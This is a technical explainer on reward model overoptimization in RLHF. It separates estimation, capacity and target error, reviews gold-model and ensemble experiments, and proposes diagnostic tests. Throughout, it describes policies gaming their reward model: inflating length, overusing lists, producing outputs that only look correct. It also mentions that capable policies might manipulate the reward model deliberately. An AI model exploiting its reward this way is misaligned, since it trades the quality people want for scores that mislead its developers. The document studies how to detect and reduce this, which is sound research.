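# Better preference labels or larger reward models: which errors each can reduce when a language model overoptimizes its reward

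## What overoptimization is and which errors in a reward model cause it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which response people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each situation a distribution over actions. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

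Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but quality stagnates or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result of that check instead of the reward model's score. But in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still consider preference-based training necessary for subjective qualities such as helpfulness, tone and style.

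### From comparisons to an optimized policy

Developers usually start by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on good example responses. The resulting model is the initial policy. For each prompt, they sample two responses, mostly from the initial policy or a recent version of it, and a rater marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that later work often uses as a template, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released about 65,000 such comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

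Next comes the reward model. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place one that returns a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). Since the formula contains only differences, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

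The last step is to optimize the policy against the scores, commonly by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and many small updates to the policy make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters.

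Either way the distribution of responses moves away from where it began. The customary measure of the move is the KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) of the optimized policy π from the initial policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

This log ratio is zero when the two policies are identical. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to penalize drift. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

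For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n−1)/n. If u is the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score lower than a given response, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the initial policy, and its density for the highest-scoring of n draws is n·u^(n−1). The distance is the average log of that density over the highest-scoring draws, which equals log n + (n−1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. With natural logarithms, the distance is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so a sixtyfold increase in sampling adds only about four units.

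The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true distance and can be far off. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is close for long responses because each one is very improbable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL distance tracks how far one method has gone but should not be used to compare the two.

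### The peak and the fall

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization produced better summaries. With further optimization, the labelers' preference for the policy's summaries fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so people tended to like the summaries less when the reward model ranked them higher.

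Optimizing an imperfect score does not always make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so expected quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in score, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, expected quality rises half as much as the score. Because this fraction is always positive, more optimization never lowers expected quality in this model.

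An actual decline therefore requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length. Optimization then makes answers far longer than any the raters saw, and at those lengths longer answers are no longer better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a compatible view from probability theory. Errors that are independent of quality do not cause a decline if they are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, and the errors of the reward models in that work appeared to be light-tailed. The paper therefore conjectures that error and quality depend on each other, so that whatever earns a response an undeserved score also tends to make it worse, and it calls for more research.

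Summary length in the summarization project is a small example of a feature that optimization could exploit. Labelers made minimal edits that improved summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against that model therefore has an incentive to write longer summaries than people prefer.

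### Three differences that add up to the error

Someone with money to spend needs to know where such an error comes from. Four rewards are involved. The intended reward is the quality that the developers want, whether or not raters can see it. The label target is the reward that would explain the raters' choices if every pair received an unlimited number of labels. The best reward in the class is the closest approximation to the label target that a reward model of the given size and kind can represent. The learned reward is what training actually yields. For any response, and with all four on a common zero and scale, the following holds:

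learned reward − intended reward
= (learned reward − best reward in the class) [estimation error]
+ (best reward in the class − label target) [capacity error]
+ (label target − intended reward) [target error]

This follows from arithmetic because the intermediate quantities cancel. Statisticians call the first two terms statistical error and representation error, and Liu and colleagues cite recent theory that also separates them in preference learning. The third term arises only when the labels may be wrong about what matters.

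Suppose the raters for a coding assistant read programs without running them. If they consistently prefer a tidy, well-commented program with a hidden bug to an ugly one that works, the label target ranks the buggy program higher, which is target error. If careful raters do catch such bugs but the reward model is too small to follow the program's logic, the resulting error is capacity error. If the model could follow the logic but has seen only forty comparisons in that programming language, the error is estimation error. The trained assistant's responses may look much the same in all three cases.

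Stiennon and colleagues attributed the decline in their experiment to the reward model's limited capacity and to the small amount of comparison data, which came from a relatively narrow distribution of summaries. These causes correspond to the first two terms. The third had already caused trouble in an earlier project they built on, where labelers and researchers had different notions of quality, and the policy produced summaries that labelers rated highly and researchers rated fairly low. A larger reward model, or more labels from the same people under the same instructions, would have reproduced the labelers' notion more faithfully.

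Label noise, meaning mistakes that vary from one labelling to the next, belongs to the estimation term. Suppose raters pick the wrong response in a random quarter of comparisons. A response that would win 90% of the time without noise then wins 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% of the time, and one that would win 10% wins 30%. The noise narrows the gaps between responses but doesn't change their order, so enough labels will still give the correct ranking, though reaching the same certainty takes several times as many.

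### Why coverage is not a fourth term

Each of the three differences varies in size with the response. An error may be negligible on ordinary responses and huge on the peculiar ones that optimization finds. Coverage, or how well the labelled responses represent those that the optimized policy produces, determines how much of each error the policy is exposed to, so it is not a separate term.

Estimation error arises because the reward model can fit poorly where labels are scarce. Capacity error arises when the reward model is too small to match the label target everywhere, so training favours accuracy on the responses in the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the parameters that minimize expected loss on the initial policy's responses generally differ from those that minimize it on a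 later policy's responses. Even unlimited comparisons from the initial policy lead to the first set of parameters, so collecting more of them does not remove the mismatch. If the model could represent the raters' reward exactly, the same parameters would be optimal for both policies.

Target error can vary in the same way. Raters may judge a plain answer reliably and still misjudge one that optimization has made persuasive.

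Average error on labelled pairs is therefore a poor guide to the damage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that if the policy is flexible enough to express whatever the reward model rewards, its shortfall in true reward is at most the reward model's largest error in the gap between any two responses. This bound depends on the worst pair, and optimization tends to lead to pairs with large errors. Experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) are consistent with this, as reward models of similar accuracy produced distinctly different overoptimization.

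### Where the split is less clean than it looks

The three terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If raters overrate a confident tone by 0.5 points, and a small reward model that is barely sensitive to tone falls 0.4 points short of the raters' bonus, the total error is 0.1. Replacing the small model with one that matches the raters' preferences perfectly increases the error to 0.5. Removing one error can therefore make the policy worse, and the sum of the three terms' absolute values is only an upper limit on the size of the total error.

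Disagreement among raters is a harder problem, because it can leave no single correct label. Even for short summaries, the researchers in the summarization project agreed on only 73% of pairs. With one label per pair, nobody can tell whether a surprising choice was a mistake or a different view of what makes a good summary. The reward model still gives each response one score, so training has to combine the raters' preferences by some rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to RLHF, explains that with unlimited comparisons and a fully expressive model, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that it beats one drawn at random from the set under comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the same rule applies whenever the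 reward model's input omits something that influences the labels, such as the rater's identity.

The Borda score depends on which responses are in the set. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but the fit puts B first because B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. B's average is higher because every rater prefers it to C. If C is removed from the data, A comes first, although no rater has changed their mind. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target (average preferences, those of a subgroup, or personal ones) as an open question that comes before any estimation. So when raters disagree, "label target" has to mean the reward that the fit would approach for a stated group of raters and a stated set of responses.

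The same rule means that random mistakes stay in the estimation term only when they are about equally common on all pairs. Suppose A is truly better than B and B is better than C, but A is long and hard to check. Raters favour A over either rival 51% of the time, and B over C 99% of the time. B then wins 74% of its comparisons on average and A wins 51%. B therefore ranks first even with unlimited labels, so the random mistakes have produced a target error.

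Better labels and larger reward models can each reduce more than one kind of error. A larger reward model has more capacity, but it usually also starts from a more capable pretrained language model and learns more from each comparison. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A larger model therefore also reduces estimation error. Similarly, expert raters may make fewer random mistakes as well as fewer consistent ones.

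### Experiments with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because each point on the curve needs many labels, the differences are often small, and a study of model size or data needs many curves. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treating its score as true quality.

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained it on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy by best-of-n or reinforcement learning and scored the responses with the gold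 model throughout optimization. The gold score rose and then fell, as human preference had in the summarization work, and the curves were regular enough to fit with formulas.

The design includes two of the three error terms. The proxies are smaller than the gold model, which creates capacity error, and they learn from a finite sample, which creates estimation error. There is no label noise, because the gold model's labels are always consistent. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added label noise in part of their experiments for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reversing a random 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion.

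Neither study includes target error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition and so the label target is the intended reward. Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work that it leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They mention labelers who choose what only appears to match their intent, as in an earlier project where a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Coste and colleagues reverse labels at random, which does not reproduce this error because a consistent preference for convincing fakes does not average out as random mistakes do.

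Experiments of this kind can therefore show how well a larger reward model or more comparisons reduce capacity and estimation error. They cannot show the value of having an expert annotator correct a consistent mistake, because the setup contains no such mistakes. Even for capacity and estimation error, it is uncertain whether the results transfer to human raters. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, and a proxy may imitate a larger model of its own family more easily than it imitates a person.

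## How to find out which error dominates

A developer cannot infer from published experiments which error dominates in a particular reward model, because raters, prompts and policies differ between projects. Five tests on the developer's own system can help. The easiest uses only existing comparisons, while the others need new labels, an optimized policy or several reward models. No test isolates one error perfectly, so the developer has to interpret the results together.

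### Why a benchmark score is a weak guide

Most developers already know their reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark, which is the share of response pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher score. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined how well such benchmark results predict overoptimization. They tested 14 open reward models on mathematics problems, where an answer key supplies the true quality. For each model, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and plotted the reward model's score and the true quality against the amount of optimization. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-quality curve, which is zero if the score tracks true quality throughout.

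They then built 16 kinds of test set and checked how much of the variation in this measure each could account for. One kind followed the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and paired a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. It accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation, probably in part because of length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass by recognizing the style. When the correct solutions were also machine-written and the incorrect ones came from a random mix of models, the figure rose to between 60% and 82%. The best design accounted for 84% to 94%. It compared three correct solutions with three incorrect ones from varied models and counted a success only if every correct solution outscored every incorrect one.

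The test set designs that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n were not the best at predicting performance after PPO, so Kim and colleagues advise against tuning a benchmark to predict overoptimization alone. They also did not test larger reward models, and because they used an answer key, their results don't cover rater error. Their findings still support building the held-out set from several responses per prompt, drawn from several models. The similarly titled *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also found that, on a fixed budget, adding responses per prompt helps more than adding prompts.

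Even a better benchmark combines all the errors into one number, so the developer has to change one thing at a time to separate them.

### Vary the model size and the amount of data

The developer trains reward models of several sizes, each on several subsets of the existing comparisons, and records each trained model's loss on held-out comparisons. If a model's loss keeps falling as its data grows, estimation error remains. If a small model's loss levels off while a larger one's keeps falling, capacity error is limiting the small model. Suppose that going from 60,000 to 120,000 comparisons lowers the small model's loss by 0.001 and the large model's by 0.015. More comparisons would then improve the large model considerably but barely improve the small one.

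Gao and colleagues ran a grid like this against their gold model. They also checked whether small datasets did badly only because training was too short. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. The data axis therefore has to vary the number of distinct comparisons.

Returns tend to diminish as either the reward model or the amount of data grows, with no clear point where they stop. Validation loss in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fell as a power law in the number of parameters when there was enough data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, unless a limit on KL distance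 restricts it first. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only 11%. Each amount of data in the grid should therefore be a multiple of the previous one, and the developer should compare how much improvement the same sum of money buys on each axis.

Capacity error shows up as a gap between model sizes that persists as the data grows. Improvement with size alone does not prove that capacity was the problem, because a larger model usually also learns more from each comparison. An average over all prompts can hide a persistent gap, so it helps to read the grid separately for each domain. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. More data made the 7-billion-parameter model worse on some difficult coding and science benchmarks, while the largest model improved consistently.

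The grid can also miss target error and poor coverage. It misses target error because the held-out labels come from the same raters as the training labels, so a model that copies the raters' biases more closely gets a lower loss. It can miss poor coverage because the held-out responses usually come from the initial policy. A lower loss also may not make a reward model harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and data, but found only weak evidence for this.

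If performance is flat along both axes, the reward model may have reached the limit set by label noise. The developer needs a second set of labels to find that limit.

### Relabel a sample with the same kind of rater

A second group of similar raters, under the same instructions, labels a random sample of the old pairs without seeing the original labels. Suppose the two labels match 73% of the time, which is the rate that *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites from earlier work on general instructions. Assume that each rater picks the correct response with the same probability q on every pair, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

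q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

A reward model that always picked the correct response would match a single label only when the rater was right, or 84% of the time. This agreement ceiling is the best score any model can expect against single labels, so a reward model with a held-out accuracy of 72% is 12 points below the best possible score. If its mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes, its probability p of picking the correct response satisfies 0.84p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.82. Under the same assumptions, the lowest average loss a model can expect is about 0.44, compared with 0.69 for a model that guesses.

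Any error in the measured agreement rate carries over to the ceiling. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on a rate of 73% is about four points either way, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 81% to 87%. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of human preference labels at 60–75%, which corresponds to ceilings of 72–85%.

The assumption that raters are equally accurate on every pair is doubtful. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats mistakes as more likely when two responses are close in quality. In an extreme case, raters are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. They still agree with each other on 46 + 27 = 73% of pairs, but a perfect model would match only 73% of their labels. As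 long as raters do no worse than chance on any pair, the real ceiling is between 73% in this case and 84% under equal accuracy. A reward model at 72% could therefore have almost no room to improve on such labels.

The agreement rate does not reveal consistent bias, because raters who share a bias agree with each other. In the calculation, a label is correct if it matches the label target, which includes the bias. Suppose each rater independently makes mistakes on 10% of pairs, and all raters also share a bias toward the wrong response on 20% of pairs. Two raters agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, the same as without the bias, and the ceiling is 90%. A reward model that reached this ceiling would still prefer the wrong response on 20% of pairs.

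Agreement may be low because raters are careless or because they want different things. Asking the same people to label the same pairs again some weeks later helps to distinguish these causes, since careless raters will often contradict their earlier choices, while raters with settled views mostly won't.

Instructions also affect how often annotators agree. In the *DMoERM* experiment, annotators compared pieces of creative text. One group chose a favourite directly, while another first scored five qualities such as readability and logic. The second group agreed more often on the final choice. So if a developer changes the instructions between the two rounds, the agreement rate no longer measures the original noise. The new instructions may also have changed which response raters prefer, so higher agreement alone is not evidence of lower target error.

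### Relabel the same sample with better-informed raters

To look for target error, the developer needs raters who are better informed than the original ones. They might be specialists, or ordinary raters with more time, access to sources and permission to run the code. Model-written critiques can also help them. The developer then compares their choices with the original labels, allowing for noise in both.

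Suppose ordinary raters match their own label target 84% of the time, as above, and better-informed raters agree with one another on 90.5% of pairs, which implies that each matches their group's target 95% of the time. If both groups had the same target, their labels would match 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 81% of the time. Suppose they match only 70% of the time, and let s be the share of pairs on which the groups' targets differ. On those pairs the labels match 19% of the time, so 0.81(1 − s) + 0.19s = 0.70 and s is about 0.17 or 0.18. More labels from the ordinary raters would not correct the errors on these pairs. This comparison would detect a mismatch like the one between labelers and researchers in the earlier summarization project.

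The result depends on whether the better-informed raters' judgments are closer to the intended reward. A programmer who runs the code and finds a bug has corrected a mistake, but one who prefers terse explanations may just have different tastes from the assistant's users. Having raters write short reasons for their choices helps to separate corrections from differences in taste. Specialists can also share a bias with ordinary raters, which makes the measured difference too small. A sample of old responses may also contain few examples of what the optimized policy will learn to exploit.

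### Label the optimized policy's responses

The next step is to optimize a policy against the reward model and have raters compare the policy's responses. If the reward model predicts these new labels much less accurately than labels on the initial policy's responses, its training data covers the optimized policy's responses poorly.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the initial probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the error that matters for the policy is therefore an exponentially weighted version of the error on the initial policy's responses. If β is 0.5, a response that scores two points higher than another gets about 55 (e⁴) times the weight. Mistakenly high scores on rare responses hardly affect ordinary held-out accuracy but can have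 a large effect on the policy.

Where an answer key exists, this test is easy enough to run throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a reward meant to express the probability that an answer is correct, and checked the reward on all 25,600 answers the policy produced in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not learned to get more reward than its accuracy justified. A reward that rose above the accuracy during training would have been a sign of overoptimization.

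Developers who have to pay for human labels could first use the comparisons they already have to roughly estimate the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues train reward models on old comparisons, weighting each one by how much more likely the current policy is than the initial policy to produce both responses. Developers can apply the same weights to held-out comparisons to get the estimate. The method works only while the two policies overlap. At a KL distance of 6, the average log ratio for a response is 6, so a typical pair from the current policy has a weight of around e¹², or 160,000, and a handful of comparisons largely determines the estimate.

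The reward model's accuracy can also fall just because the optimized policy's responses to a prompt are often more alike than the initial policy's, which makes them harder to tell apart. The developer should measure rater agreement on the new pairs and compare the reward model's accuracy with the new ceiling set by that agreement. The developer can also pair each optimized response with one from the initial policy. If the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the optimized response 88% of the time and they do so 55% of the time, the similarity of the optimized responses to one another can't explain the difference.

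*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends monitoring responses that have unusually high rewards but weak independent support. Checking these responses is a good way to find exploits, but only a random sample gives a fair estimate of accuracy.

Poor coverage can enlarge any of the three errors. Adding some of the new labels to the training data helps show which one has grown. If the reward model's accuracy recovers on the new responses and holds on the old ones, the problem was estimation error. If it improves on the new responses only by getting worse on the old ones, it probably lacks the capacity to fit both. Detecting target error also requires better-informed raters to judge some of the new responses, because ordinary raters may like the feature that the policy has learned to exaggerate.

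### Train several reward models and look at where they disagree

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. If its members score the same response very differently, the data has not determined the score, which is a sign of estimation error. The developer can compute this disagreement without new labels and send those responses to raters.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles to make optimization more conservative. They trained five reward models on identical comparisons, varying only the output layer's random starting values and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores in one of three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose four models score a response at about 1 and the fifth scores it at 4.8. The mean is about 1.8, so the fifth model's mistake still raises the policy's reward.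 The lowest score is about 1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives about 0.6.

In their gold-model experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score under best-of-n by about 30% compared with single models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization under best-of-n, but optimizing the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting individual members.

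These results come from a setting without target error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion, finding that reward models with similar held-out accuracy can differ greatly in what they reward. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on the summarization and assistant tasks.

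Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models chose summaries by best-of-n, the win rate over the initial policy was 90% for pretraining ensembles, 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single models, as judged by a still larger reward model. But none of the ensembles eliminated overoptimization. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant by reinforcement learning, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly half, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries became twice as long. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, all members of the ensemble gave the change a high score.

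Disagreement cannot reveal such errors. The score from one member can be written as

member's score = intended reward + error shared by all members + member's own error

The variance between members of a reward model ensemble mainly reflects estimation error. All members share the same target error because they learn from the same labels, and members of the same size and kind will share much of their capacity error. They also share some estimation error if they all learn from the same comparisons, since an accident of that sample affects each of them. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimization takes the policy and where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

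The members of ensembles that need less compute may have even more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that attach several output layers to one shared model or add small trainable adapters to it, and cites work in which the adapters were more effective against reward hacking. The members of an ensemble used for diagnosis should differ as much as the budget allows, including in their pretrained model and their sample of comparisons.

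Even when the reward models largely agree on a high score, people still need to check the response. The developer can show it to ordinary raters and to better-informed ones. If both groups dislike it, the reward models have failed to learn what the raters want, and the developer can try new labels on such responses or a larger model. If the ordinary raters like it but the better-informed raters can point to a real fault, the problem is target error.

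| Symptom | Likely error | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss keeps falling as comparisons are added, at every model size | Estimation error | Add new comparisons and check that extra passes over the old ones do not give the same gain |
| More data no longer helps a small model but still helps a larger one | Capacity error in the small model | Check domain by domain whether the gap between sizes persists as data grows |
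| Neither size nor data helps, and accuracy is near the agreement ceiling | Little measurable error left against these labels; target error if the policy is still poor | Have better-informed raters relabel the sample |
| Similar raters often disagree | Label noise or real differences in preference | Ask the same raters to label the same pairs again later |
| Similar raters agree, but better-informed raters choose differently | Target error | Ask for reasons, to separate corrected mistakes from different tastes |
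| Accuracy falls on the optimized policy's responses by more than rater agreement explains | Estimation or capacity error under poor coverage | Train on some of the new labels and see whether accuracy on the old responses suffers |
| Reward models disagree about the optimized policy's responses | Estimation error | Label the disputed responses and retrain |
| Reward models agree on high scores for responses that better-informed raters dislike | An error that all the models share | Ask ordinary raters: approval points to target error, and disapproval to capacity or estimation error |

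## What a larger reward model reduces

A larger reward model is the natural remedy if the grid of model sizes and data amounts shows a persistent gap between small and large reward models. Training it on the same comparisons does not change the label target, so any benefit must come from lower capacity error or lower estimation error. Experiments with a gold reward model measure that benefit most cleanly.

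### The size experiment

In their gold-model experiment, Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. They left out two smaller proxies because these were barely more accurate than chance and did not fit the trend.

Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and let R be the gold score, set to zero for the initial policy. Two formulas fit the curves:

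best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes further optimization reduce it more. Both values differ between proxies and between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up in new runs up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization.

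For best-of-n, α and β both change smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fits every size and only β changes. Under both methods, β falls as the reward model grows.

Gao and colleagues connect each coefficient to a type of failure from Manheim and Garrabrant's earlier taxonomy of Goodhart's law. They relate α to regressional failure, which is selection for noise. The proxy's own score rises roughly linearly with d, and the difference between its slope and α indicates how much of the apparent gain is noise. They relate β mostly to extremal failure, which is error on responses unlike the training data. This would mean that a larger reward model is more robust far from its training data. The interpretation is plausible, but it rests on the shape of the curves, and the experiment did not test the two failures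 separately.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the experiment's prompts, gives an example of such a failure with a 12-million-parameter proxy. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average curve closely, and among 30,000 responses the top one was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. A human would call it a mistake to score potholes above the riddle's usual answer, but the experiment treats gold scores as correct.

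### Where the peak moves

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), and the gold score there is

R = (α/(2β)) × (α − α/2) = α²/(4β)

(A caption in the paper's appendix labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Suppose α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.3 to 0.2. The height of the peak rises from 0.83 to 1.25, and its position moves from d = 1.67 to d = 2.5. These coefficients are invented, but they show who benefits from the change:

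| Distance d | Approximate n | Gold score, β = 0.3 | Gold score, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 1.67 | 43 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 3.33 | 180,000 | 0.00 | 1.11 |

A developer who picks the better of two responses gains little from the larger reward model. Picking the best of 43 responses yields a third more true reward than with the smaller model, and getting the full benefit requires about 1,400 samples. This example isolates the effect of β, but in the actual best-of-n fits, α also varies with reward model size.

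For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β·e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a small error in the estimate of β shifts the predicted peak a long way. A developer who switches to a larger reward model should therefore measure the stopping point again.

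In these experiments, a larger reward model raised the peak gold score, but a KL penalty did not. At a given KL distance, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty amounted to stopping early, which can keep a policy from going past the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The experiment therefore gives no reason to enlarge the reward model just because the policy has grown, but this evidence is weak because it covers only two policy sizes. They also warn that their trends may break down once policies are capable enough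 to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and policies have become far more capable since 2022.

### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) varied the size of the reward model in ordinary RLHF, without a gold model. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all based on Qwen2.5 language models, on 82,000 preference pairs. Some pairs came from public annotated datasets, and the researchers generated the others by having a strong model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. They then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe.

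The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter model, response length was much more stable. The difference also appeared on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. Its style-controlled version adjusts scores statistically for length and formatting. Training against the largest reward model produced the best style-controlled score, while training against the smallest left a substantial gap between the ordinary and style-controlled scores, which means that length and formatting accounted for much of that policy's apparent improvement.

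Accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest. On coding benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%. The RLHF recipe excluded mathematics and competitive programming prompts, so the gain on AIME25 did not come from rewarding correct solutions. A more likely cause is that RLHF made responses less repetitive and verbose, which Wang and colleagues observed in their main training runs and considered helpful for reasoning.

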